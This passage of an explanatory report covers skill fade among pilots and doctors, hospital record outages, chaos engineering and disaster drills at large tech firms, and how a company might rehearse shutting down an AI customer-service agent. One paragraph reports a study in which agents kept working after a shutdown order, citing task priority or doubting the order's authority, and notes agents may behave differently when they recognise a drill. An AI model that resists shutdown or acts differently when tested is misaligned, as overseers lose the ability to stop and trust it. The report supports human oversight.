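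The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to steer, they strayed off only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They missed 10% of altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2% under full automation. The differences during the arrival weren't statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised without both aids even sometimes.

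The 16 pilots did much worse without the flight computer, which holds the route and shows the aircraft on a map. All but one could still tune the old radio navigation equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked. They struggled when they had to keep checking where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to give up the landing by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading away from the airport. Only one pilot finished without a serious navigation error. None of them had been practising this kind of navigation.

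Casner and colleagues also made all the airspeed indicators give false readings and disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures. Every pilot noticed a problem, but 15 of the 16 flew on until the aircraft warned of a stall, and half set off that warning four or more times. The pilots were better at noticing a problem than at working out what to do about it, so a company testing its staff should check both skills.

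This study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand, so it can't show how much of the poor performance was due to lost skill. Casner and colleagues describe a much older experiment that did measure skill loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' handling of the controls held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures had become significantly worse.

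Pilots' manual flying does seem to suffer when researchers measure it more finely. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, because a pilot may become less precise without yet becoming dangerous.

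In Casner's study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Following along while the computer navigates may help pilots maintain their skill, or the pilots who do so may be more attentive and would have done better anyway. The retailer could encourage staff to check a sample of the agent's answers closely, but it shouldn't assume that this maintains their skill as well as doing the work.

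### Practice on ordinary days

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't feasible. Operators at one automated plant had apparently reached a similar conclusion, since managers had to be present at night to keep them from switching the process to manual.

Aviation regulators now give much the same advice. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. The captain should decide each time, based on the weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The FAA repeated this advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is guidance, not law.

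Both documents advise airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. Aviation has studied this problem for more than 50 years and still has no agreed number. The closest thing is the legal minimum in the United States. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot may fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments, which demands more memory and planning, only after a gap of six months or less. These rules only limit inactivity, so a pilot who just meets them isn't necessarily good.

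European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to choose the conditions for practice carefully and to check their flight data for signs that it is making flights less precise.

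Practice can also be too easy. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's true skill. Watching a pilot fly only the last few miles to the runway, with the aircraft already set up for landing, shows how well the pilot handles the aircraft but not how well they plan. In Casner's simulator study, pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues think the training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

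A retailer could make the same mistake by having its staff answer 20 tidy sample questions once a year. A better exercise would have them answer the morning's real messages, with missing order numbers and two customers who share a name, and decide what the warehouse should do.

In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits seem especially useful, because average performance over all the work can rise while unaided skill falls. But their letter doesn't report a trial of AI-off practice, so the right amount is a guess. Practice during routine work may also harm patients, because if the tool does help doctors find adenomas, they will miss some when it is off.

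### Hospitals without their records

A fallback can fail even when everyone remembers how to do the work. Hospitals face this problem when their electronic records go down and staff return to paper. A nurse may know how to give a drug but not where the blank charts are, or who now carries the prescription to the pharmacy.

These outages are common. In a survey of 50 American health-care institutions by Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh, published in 2014, 96% reported an unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70% reported one longer than eight hours. Three institutions reported that an outage, planned or unplanned, had injured at least one patient.

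In a 2018 paper, Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched about 80,000 reports of safety incidents and found 76 that described an outage of the patient record system. Almost half involved laboratory tests, and many involved confusion about which patient a sample or result belonged to or a failure to pass on information. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed the outage procedure or there was none. Staff had clearly carried it out successfully in only 21. Outages that went smoothly would rarely produce a report, so these figures don't show how often procedures fail, but they are evidence that having a procedure doesn't guarantee staff will use it.

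The US government's SAFER guides to the safe use of electronic records include one on contingency planning. Its 2016 edition recommends keeping enough paper forms on a ward to last at least eight hours and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. An eight-hour supply would have run out at least once in three years at 70% of the institutions in the 2014 survey.

Even a hospital that holds a drill every year may give each nurse very little practice. If a ward has four teams and each drill takes place during one team's shift, each nurse practises about once every four years, and someone who changes jobs every three years may never practise at all. Recording what share of the current staff have worked without the AI system in the past year would be more informative than recording that the ward held its annual drill.

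The retailer would have problems similar to the missing charts. The old staff accounts may no longer have permission to pay refunds, because only the agent has paid refunds for two years. The company may have cut its software licences from 60 to 10. The returns procedure may exist only in the agent's instructions, which were written for a model and are hard for a person to use. The one employee who remembers why some parcels need a customs form may be about to retire. A test of individual skill would miss these problems, but the retailer could find most of them in an afternoon by asking a few people to do the work with the agent off.

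### People who never did it by hand

Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A refresher course can't restore skills that operators never learned. Bainbridge argued that people taught in a classroom without practical exercises would probably not understand or remember much of what they were taught.

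The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about such people. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, points out that the study included no beginners. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was especially marked among less experienced doctors, but this can't be right, since all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

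Some experimental evidence comes from programming. In a study published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked by hand scored 67%. The AI group learned less, but only over a single short task. The study didn't test what happens to someone who works with AI for two years, or how quickly that person could catch up.

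New employees may need to do some of the work without the AI before they start to rely on it. At the retailer, they could spend a week or two answering ordinary messages by hand while an experienced colleague corrects their answers. The company would have to start this while it still employs someone who can correct them.

### How much practice is enough?

| Skill | Does it fade? | How fast? | How much practice does it need? |
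|---|---|---|---|
| Handling controls | Precision does, but basic control lasts well | Largely intact after four months | Occasional practice, if well learned at first |
| Following a procedure, navigating, finding faults | Yes, in pilots | Noticeably worse after four months | More frequent practice, amount unknown |
| Spotting growths on a screen | Studies disagree | Perhaps within three months, if at all | Unknown |
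| Answering customers | No direct evidence found | Unknown | Unknown |

Customer service has more in common with navigation than with handling an aircraft. An employee has to remember which steps come next, keep track of a case and notice when something doesn't fit. If the comparison holds, the retailer's staff will probably forget the returns policy before they forget how to use the software, and four months without practice may already be too long. Programmers who check AI-written code probably also lose the ability to find faults before the ability to type a working line, but that is a guess. METR did not test whether the developers who disliked working without AI had become worse at it.

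The retailer could test its own staff by having each person spend half a day every three months answering real messages without the agent, while someone records how many they finish and how many of their replies contain a mistake. If someone who used to handle 60 a day manages 58, staff are probably practising often enough. If the figure is 40, they should practise more often, and the retailer should use 40 in its staffing plan until the figure recovers.

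## How do software companies practise failure, and what does it achieve?

Google used a lock service called Chubby. When many copies of a program are running, Chubby makes sure that only one of them does a job that must not happen twice. Google ran it from several regions at once, and it almost never failed, so engineers on other teams began to write programs that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those programs failed too, often in ways that Google's users could see. Chubby's engineers decided that it was failing too rarely, and they began to switch it off on purpose. The retailer would be doing roughly the same thing if it had its staff answer messages without the agent for half a day every three months.

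### Reliability targets

A reliability target is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service should work. A target of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. One reason is that each extra nine in the target can cost far more than the last, and someone with an unreliable phone won't notice the improvement. The other is that people build on the service they actually get, whatever its owners have promised, as another chapter, *Service Level Objectives*, warns.

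Chubby's engineers checked its record each quarter and took it down themselves unless real failures had already used up its allowed downtime. A team that had started to rely on Chubby then discovered the dependence within months, before building much on top of it.

Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe another case. Google had servers that made internal services reachable from outside, purely for testing. Their owners promised support only within one business day, so a failure could last 48 hours before anyone had to look at it. Experimental services used the servers anyway, some of those services became critical, and a few hours of downtime then caused widespread alarm. Now the owners send a warning every quarter and block everyone except a short list of approved services. They lift the block after several hours, or sooner if it causes a major problem. They then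 list the services that shouldn't have been using the servers and help each one move elsewhere.

Neither account gives the number of dependencies found or outages avoided. But if a service stops working when engineers block the test servers, it plainly depends on them, so the list of dependencies is credible without a comparison group.

The retailer could set an uptime target for the agent, separate from its target for answering customers. At 99.5%, the agent could be off for 10.8 hours in a 90-day quarter. If real faults took up 48 minutes, ten hours would remain for practice shutdowns and precautionary pauses. This allowance might also reduce the career risk of a false alarm. A manager who paused a healthy agent eleven times, for half an hour each, would use 5.5 hours that the company had already agreed to lose. If a contacts app shows one person's private contacts to another, Google's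 engineers advise taking the whole service down while someone finds the fault.

*Planned Power Outages* (2019), a blog post from the time of California's deliberate blackouts, extends the idea to electricity. It describes an "awkward valley" in which power is reliable enough that people stop preparing for outages, but not reliable enough for their lives to depend on it. Some Californians needed electricity to breathe safely at night or to keep their insulin cold. The post proposes that insurance cover backup power for medical equipment, and that a test outage be held whenever about a year has passed without a real one. The backup power has to come first, because a test outage without it could injure people and would only confirm a known danger.

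### The method of chaos engineering

Google's planned outages discourage people from depending on a service too much. Chaos engineering, the practice of causing controlled failures in a running system, is mainly a way to find weaknesses. Engineers at Netflix named the practice. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method, and *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the software Netflix later used to run it. Both papers use the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching, as an example.

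1. The engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many people successfully start a video each second. The number rises and falls so regularly over the day that engineers can compare it with the previous week's.
2. They predict that the measure will stay normal during a particular failure. If bookmarks fail, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to start from the beginning.
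3. They cause a realistic failure, in this case by returning an error to every request for a bookmark.
4. They limit the blast radius, which is the share of users or work that the experiment can affect. The software picks 1% of viewers at random to lose their bookmarks and another 1% as a control group.
5. They stop if harm appears. The software counts successful and failed starts every second, and ends the experiment early if the affected viewers do much worse than the control group.
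6. They fix what broke and run the experiment again, because engineers change the system hundreds of times a day and an old result soon becomes unreliable.

Netflix experiments on paying customers because, according to Basiri and colleagues, no test environment can reproduce the whole of Netflix and imitation customers don't behave like real ones. In a book for O'Reilly, Netflix engineers add that there is no point in running an experiment you are certain will cause serious trouble. They recommend fixing the known weakness first and then looking for unknown ones.

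### Netflix's servers and regions

Netflix began in 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that picks servers at random and shuts them down. It runs on weekdays during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. By 2017, every engineer at Netflix routinely designed services to survive the loss of a server. About once a month, Netflix also held an exercise called Chaos Kong, which simulated the loss of a whole Amazon region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its data centres. Netflix couldn't switch off the region itself, so its engineers sent all of that region's viewers to other regions and watched what happened.

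In a real failure on 20 September 2015, Amazon's DynamoDB database had trouble in one region and more than 20 other Amazon services failed with it. Some of the largest websites were intermittently unavailable over six to eight hours. Netflix was down for only a few minutes, according to *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018), and the company credited the Chaos Kong exercises for this.

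The drills probably helped, but they weren't the only change. On Christmas Eve 2012, more than two years after Chaos Monkey began, a fault in a single Amazon region caused a significant outage at Netflix. Before the later failure, Netflix arranged to run its service from several regions at once, which is itself an expensive fallback. Separating the effect of the drills would require a comparison with a company that had the same spare regions but no drills, and nobody has described one.

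The experiments on individual services provide better evidence, because each has its own control group. By 2019 they had revealed several waiting times that engineers had set wrongly. In one test, the software slowed a service by about 900 milliseconds, and the program that called it waited so long that it ran out of capacity and began rejecting other requests. The experiments also exposed services that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended, much like the dependencies on Chubby.

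These tests also missed things. In 2019 Basiri and colleagues reported that Netflix had tested what happened when one service returned errors, and the rest of the system kept working. In an incident after that test, the service's servers all disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, which the test had not covered because it simulated only one way for the service to fail.

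Netflix at first let each team decide whether to run experiments. Only a few teams did so regularly, even after a central team simplified the software and offered advice, so the central team began to generate and run experiments itself. Uptake was low even though Netflix was already famous for this practice, so a company that makes shutdown drills optional should probably expect few of them.

### Google's disaster tests

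Google's yearly disaster tests also check whether people know what to do, which a program that shuts down servers can't. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates the programme to 2006 and describes its purpose as exposing unexpected risks by causing failures in critical systems and business processes. The tests last several days and involve hundreds of staff, and the organisers prevent some leaders and experts from helping.

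In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near the headquarters in Mountain View and took down a data centre. Network Computing reports that some engineers had arranged for their systems to fall back to office workstations, but the workstations became inaccessible when the login system failed. Staff successfully moved an approval-tracking system to a new location, but it was useless there because everyone who could approve anything, or appoint someone else to do so, was in Mountain View.

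Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, has described other failures that engineers would not have found by reading code. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, but the line could hold only 40 callers. When a data centre had to run on generators for a long time, its staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvals. Google had a procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it, so they found an employee who was willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

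These stories support including people in drills, but they also show how much a drill can leave out. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy had "corrected a lot of our assumptions". In February 2017, after more than a decade of yearly tests, a fault logged millions of people out of Google's services. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that Google's teams had expected to manage such an incident through Google's own chat and video services.

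They also describe an emergency measure that nobody had tested properly. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way to reduce the load on the system. It didn't end the outage, and it set off a chain of further failures. Google has since tested its recovery measures more heavily. If an organisation has never used its AI off switch, shutting the system down could similarly cause more damage than the fault.

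### Emptying a data centre

Facebook, now Meta, ran much larger drills far more often. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes software that moves work out of a failing data centre and into healthy ones. Facebook used this software in several drills a week, at both busy and quiet times. Once a quarter it ran a harsher test that cut a data centre off completely.

Facebook's first drills involved only the web servers, took more than ten hours and ran into many interruptions. After several years, the company could move all user traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes. Engineers were also improving the software over the same period, so the drills don't account for all of the improvement. But before the drills became regular, the engineers had often lost time in real disasters because their emergency tools were out of date.

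By 2018 Facebook had used Maelstrom in more than 100 real outages. In one of them, a change to a settings file crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Engineers noticed after two minutes and moved the traffic away in another seven. Finding the cause took 20 minutes, but because the engineers moved the traffic first, users had trouble for about nine minutes instead of at least 22.

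Facebook had asked its teams to list their dependencies and had traced the messages between programs, but Veeraraghavan and colleagues found drills more reliable than the traces and logs for finding dependencies. During one drill, staff brought web traffic back at minute 55 while a service that nobody knew it needed was still off. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued until someone restored that service at minute 375.

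Web traffic also took longer to return, about 50 minutes compared with ten to move out, because engineers did not want to overload systems that had been idle. After one real network failure, a storage system catching up on missed data copied it at more than ten times the normal rate, which crowded out other services and caused a new incident. The retailer could have similar trouble if it switched its agent back on while the warehouse was still working by hand, since both might send a replacement for the same lost parcel.

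Maelstrom works only when there is somewhere healthy to send the work. If malicious requests are causing the crashes, moving them elsewhere spreads the problem, so engineers move a small share first and check the effect. In October 2021, Facebook had nowhere healthy to send its work. *When the Safety Net Eats the Trapeze Artist* (2026) recounts how an engineer, during routine maintenance, gave a command meant to measure the capacity of the network between Facebook's data centres. A tool that should have caught the mistake had a bug, and the whole network went down. The servers that tell browsers where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they stopped announcing themselves, as their designers had intended for a smaller failure.

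### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that run the drills, and often from the engineers who built the tools. A company whose programme wasted money has little reason to write a paper about it. Claims about what would have happened without the drills are also hard to check. On the conference site @Scale, for example, engineers write that an incident would have been substantially worse if they had not tested their recovery tools beforehand. They may well be right, but they had no similar incident without the testing to compare it with.

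Independent research has grown, but it hasn't established whether drills reduce outages, which would require comparing similar organisations with and without them. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025), a study of the practice on the code-sharing site GitHub, sorts earlier work into studies of adoption, which can show who runs experiments, evaluations of tools, which can show whether a tool finds faults, and summaries of practice. Two recent reviews, *Chaos Engineering* (2024) and *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), draw on many blog posts and guides by practitioners and vendors, so they inherit much of the same bias.

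Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* is a useful outside account because its author wasn't selling a tool. It describes a team whose system kept failing at random because of a real fault. Each week the team made the system slightly more redundant, until it could keep running without services that had once seemed essential. Repeated failure can clearly motivate people to prepare, at least when they feel the effects themselves, but the post can't show whether a planned drill every three months would motivate them as much.

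The practice has lasted. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Introduces Chaos Engineering Framework and Recipes for Distributed Systems* reports that in November 2025 Google's cloud business published a guide to it for customers, with ready-made experiments. But its survival is weak evidence that it works, because companies keep up plenty of practices that do little good. A large company could produce much better evidence by having its teams start drills on randomly chosen dates, then comparing outages in teams that had started with outages in teams still waiting.

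There is good evidence that drills uncover hidden dependencies and out-of-date procedures, because people can see these directly when something stops. There is fairly good evidence that drills make the people and tools involved faster. Nobody has yet measured well how many outages drills prevent, or whether that justifies the expense.

### Harm to real users

Deliberate failures can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Google's disaster tests have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue, even though a command centre monitored every test.

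The usual justification for practising failure is that a small planned failure replaces a large unplanned one. If a company runs a weekly experiment that takes the service away from 1% of its users for an hour, the average user loses about 31 minutes a year. One six-hour outage for everybody takes away as much service as eleven and a half years of these experiments, so they are worthwhile if they prevent one such outage in a decade. Most experiments also take away much less than the whole service, and a Netflix viewer may lose only a bookmark.

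Netflix limits the harm further by running automated experiments only from nine to five on weekdays, affecting no more than 5% of traffic in any region, and running none while a region is already having problems. Google exempts services that its engineers know would fail a test, and counts them as having failed without causing an outage to confirm it.

An average can hide harm to a small group, though. If an experiment stops Netflix from working on one unusual brand of television, the total number of video starts barely changes, so the automatic stop isn't triggered. Netflix could include more owners of that brand to detect the problem, but its engineers have been reluctant to expose more of them to the failure. The arithmetic also counts every lost hour equally, which is reasonable when people are watching films but not when a customer with no heating is trying to reach an energy supplier.

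### When the component is an AI

A server is usually either up or down, and Netflix can tell within seconds whether people are still watching. But an AI component's replacement may keep working while doing the job worse. If the retailer's staff take over from the agent and answer as many messages as it did, the number of answers will look normal even if a fifth of them give the wrong returns policy. Customers may not complain until a week later, when the refund fails to arrive. An automatic stop would react far too late, so someone has to read the replies during the drill.

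Ordinary software has some of this problem too. Netflix shows everyone the same list of popular films when its recommendation service fails. Its engineers check that viewers still start videos, but that doesn't show whether viewers enjoy what they find.

A test with a small blast radius is also less informative when people are the fallback. One per cent of the energy supplier's 10,000 daily cases is 100, which two of its 50 staff could handle before the end of the day. The test would succeed without showing whether the staff could handle the other 9,900.

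People change their behaviour during a drill, which programs seldom do. The developers in METR's study held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Staff who hear that the agent will be off on Thursday can do the same, which will make the shutdown look less disruptive than it would be in an emergency. In Google's earthquake exercise, engineers locked out of their computers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias. People also forget and change jobs, so a fallback that passed in March may fail in September even if the code hasn't changed.

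In most chaos experiments, a program shuts down a server and the engineers find out whether the rest of the system keeps running, so nobody has to decide to give anything up. In a real AI shutdown, someone has to stop a system that still seems to be working, because of a warning that is probably false. Chubby is the closer precedent, because Google's engineers switched it off while it was working well, but they had made that decision months earlier in calm conditions. If a retailer's drill begins with a member of the testing team switching off the agent, it leaves out the decision to shut down, which is the step at which the manager of the Claymore platform hesitated.

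## How would an organisation run an AI shutdown drill?

A full drill should begin with a warning and leave the decision to the person on duty, but an organisation shouldn't start with one. If the retailer has never switched its agent off, it should first work out on paper what would stop, then try the fallback while the agent is still running. The times below are a guess at how long a first round would take.

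| Stage | Time needed | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| List where AI is used and what relies on it | Two weeks | None |
| Name who may order a shutdown, and on what signs | An afternoon | None |
| Talk through a scenario | Two hours | None |
| Run the fallback alongside the agent | A week | None |
| Switch off for a small share of work | Half a day | About 5% |
| Switch off completely | Two hours, later a whole day | Everyone who writes in |
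| Restart and clear the backlog | Hours or days | Those still waiting |
| Fix what broke and repeat | Within a month | Depends on the fault |

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj calls for drills of this general kind. Maharaj doubts that anyone will use an off switch unless working human backups are in place, because the economic incentives against switching the system off are too strong.

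### The list and the people in charge

The list needs an entry for each place where AI does part of the work, giving the model and version, the supplier, the data it reads, the actions it can take and everyone who uses its output. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, an article from an industry body for cloud security, recommends a similar inventory but advises starting with the decisions that have the most serious consequences. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes sorting AI components by how critical they are and how hard they would be to replace. The retailer's agent ranks high on both, so it should come before a feature that summarises product reviews.

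The first list will be incomplete. For example, the customer-service team may not know that the fraud team reads the agent's notes. Writing each entry as a prediction, such as "if the agent is off for two hours, warehouse staff will have to label lost parcels themselves", lets the drill test it. Anything that breaks but isn't on the list counts as a hidden dependency.

The company then writes down who may stop the agent. The person on duty should be able to pause it without asking anyone, and a senior manager can decide whether to extend a pause beyond, say, four hours. Someone else should approve the restart, so that the person facing the growing queue doesn't also have to judge whether the repair worked.

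The signs that trigger a shutdown need numerical thresholds, which the company can set beforehand with the break-even rule. Staff could argue during an incident about whether refunds are "unusual", so the sign should be something like "more than 20 refunds to one bank account in an hour". The company should also have a rule for trouble that nobody foresaw, like OpenAI's rule that staff pause an agent if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

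### Talking through a warning

In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and say what they would do as a story unfolds. The organiser might tell the night supervisor that the monitor has raised an alarm and that two customers have received emails meant for someone else. The supervisor has to decide what to do while a clock runs, and the warehouse and finance managers describe what they would do next. After 20 minutes, the organiser adds that the supplier isn't answering the phone. Leach suggests a similar first exercise that combines a silent model failure, a problem at a supplier and a decision to suspend the AI's autonomy.

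Most of the alarms in these exercises should turn out to be false, as about eleven in twelve would with the imaginary monitor described earlier. A supervisor who practises only with real dangers gets no experience of being wrong. The organiser should judge the decision by what the supervisor knew at the time, with the supervisor's managers present. That might reduce the fear of blame, though it is unclear how much of the effect would last until a real alarm.

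These conversations are good at revealing missing telephone numbers and confusion about who is in charge, but they are a poor test of whether the fallback works, because anybody can say "we would answer the messages by hand".

### Running the fallback alongside the agent

For the next week, the fallback writes replies to copies of real messages, but customers receive only the agent's replies. Reviewers grade both sets without knowing which came from the agent.

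The reviewers need a fairly large sample to compare error rates. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its answers wrong and the staff get 6% wrong. In 100 messages each, that is two mistakes against six, which could easily be chance. In 500 each, it is ten against thirty, which is hard to explain by chance.

This stage is safe for customers, but it takes extra staff time, and it can't reveal hidden dependencies because the warehouse still gets the agent's labels.

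### Switching off a little, then everything

The company next sends a small, random share of conversations to the fallback. A 1% test is too easy for the energy supplier's 50 staff, but the supplier can correct this by assigning fewer people. Ten staff sharing 600 cases have the same workload per person as 50 staff sharing 3,000.

Before the drill starts, the organisers agree when they will end it early. They might turn the agent back on if an urgent case waits more than 30 minutes or if more than one reply in ten is wrong. Someone has to read the replies to apply the second rule. Shelby likewise advises companies to decide in advance how inaccurate an AI system's output may become before they treat the system as having failed.

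The first complete shutdown might last two hours on a quiet weekday morning, with everyone told in advance. Later ones should take place on a busy Monday and eventually on a date that only the organisers know. The person on duty receives a warning, decides whether to shut the system down, and operates the switch personally. Two hours is long enough to test the changeover. A whole day also tests the handover between shifts and any job that runs overnight, but it could still miss a report that finance produces every Friday.

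The agent may not stop at once. Leach writes that when several security chiefs tested a kill switch, they found that some AI services kept running and staff had to isolate them step by step. The article gives no details of these cases, and Rubrik, a security vendor, contributed to it, but the problem is easy to believe. At the retailer, refunds the agent had already queued might go out for another ten minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. The retailer's warehouse, for example, would still be sending replacements for every parcel the agent had labelled "lost" that morning.

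A drill should also not rely on asking the agent to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that inserts a shutdown order into a recorded task and gives the agent a way to check that the order is genuine. When agents carried on, the reasons they gave included putting the task first and doubting the order's authority. An agent might also recognise a drill, so its cooperation during one is weak evidence that it would stop in an emergency. The retailer's switch cuts off the agent's messages without needing its cooperation, but the retailer should check that the switch also cuts off the agent's access to payments.

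### When the off switch causes the outage

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, took part of that network down by using a kill switch. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building web pages. Their change didn't work with an internal testing tool, which nobody needed at the time, so they switched the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the kill switch correctly skipped the rule that ran the tool, but other code then tried to read that rule's results, which didn't exist, and crashed. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

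Engineers had used this kill switch several times before, and they followed the written procedure this time. But they had never used it on a rule that started another set of rules, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years. The change reached every server within seconds, without the gradual release that Cloudflare uses for new software. A trial on a single server with the same settings would probably have exposed the bug.

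Seventeen days earlier, a longer outage at Cloudflare had begun with an AI component. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a bot. Every few minutes, it sends its servers a new file of "features", the traits that the model considers. Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. These pushed the number of features from about 60 to over the limit of 200, and the software that directs traffic crashed. Most traffic recovered about three hours later, after engineers restored an earlier copy of the file.

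During the outage, engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic software, which had a milder form of the same problem. It kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. In *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published that December, Cloudflare concluded that its software should have let visitors through with a reasonable default score when the model failed. Any company can test what its other software will do without the AI's answer by briefly shutting the AI off for a small share of traffic.

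One remedy Prince listed in November was to add more global kill switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) praises kill switches as a way to change a system that is behaving unexpectedly, but notes that every such feature adds complexity and can therefore create new kinds of failure. The December outage supports both points. A company is probably right to add the switch, but it should treat the switch as software that may have bugs.

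According to Cloudflare's plan, security controls also kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. A drill can test for this by having the night supervisor operate the switch from home without using the normal login system.

Under the plan, changes to both settings and software will roll out gradually, and the old settings will return automatically if errors rise. But a gradual rollout would delay an emergency stop. The retailer could rehearse its switch on 1% of conversations and then 10%, so that it has good reason to trust the switch when it has to stop everything at once.

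Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows the benefit of preparing an off switch. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added a new check on customers' usage limits and a "red button" to turn it off. A policy with blank fields then made the new code crash worldwide. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The button was ready to use after about 25 minutes and took effect everywhere within 40. Without it, they would have had to write and release a fix, which would presumably have taken longer.

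A rehearsal might still have shortened the roughly 15 minutes between finding the cause and having the button ready. Google also took about an hour to post its first public notice, because the outage had disabled the page where it reports outages.

### Restarting without doing things twice

In Google's largest regions, recovery took much longer than the shutdown. So many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. In November, a backlog of login attempts also overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard after engineers had fixed the main fault. The problem lasted until about 15:30, an hour after most traffic had recovered.

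An AI agent adds another difficulty because it may be stopped partway through an action. Suppose it had sent the bank an instruction to pay a refund but hadn't yet recorded the payment. After the restart, the customer may get the money twice if the agent sends the instruction again, or get nothing if it treats the refund as paid.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this by interrupting agents' actions in a test system with a separate record of what had happened. Each of three simpler set-ups performed the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. A fuller set-up, which kept a permanent log and gave every action its own identifier, never did. But preventing repeats didn't show whether an interrupted action had happened at all. When Xu disabled the step that checks the outside system after a crash, the software could not determine this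 in any of 100 such cases.

With full protection, the system did about a seventh as much work in a given time as it did with the least careful set-up. Xu tested simple operations, such as updating a support ticket, on a single machine, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what would happen with real payments. The order of work still applies to the retailer. Before the agent acts again, staff should compare its log with the bank's records for the minutes around the shutdown and settle every doubtful refund by hand.

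The agent can then return in steps. At first it might only draft replies for staff to approve, then answer a tenth of the messages, then all of them. In Leach's view, a restarted system hasn't recovered until someone has checked its behaviour. The drill ends when the backlog is gone. The team then gives each fault an owner and a date, and repeats the part of the drill that failed as soon as the repair is ready.

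### What to measure

The results below are invented, for the retailer's first and fourth full shutdowns.

| Measure | How to take it | First drill | Fourth drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the warning to the order | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to off | From the order to the agent's last action | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time until the fallback is steady | Until the queue and the error rate stop rising | 3 hours | 40 minutes |
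| Loss of quality | Extra wrong answers per 100, compared with the agent | 6 | 2 |
| Changeover cost | Overtime and repairs, in both directions | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per hour | Extra wages, lost sales and compensation | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Hidden dependencies found | Whatever broke without being on the list | 5 | 1 |

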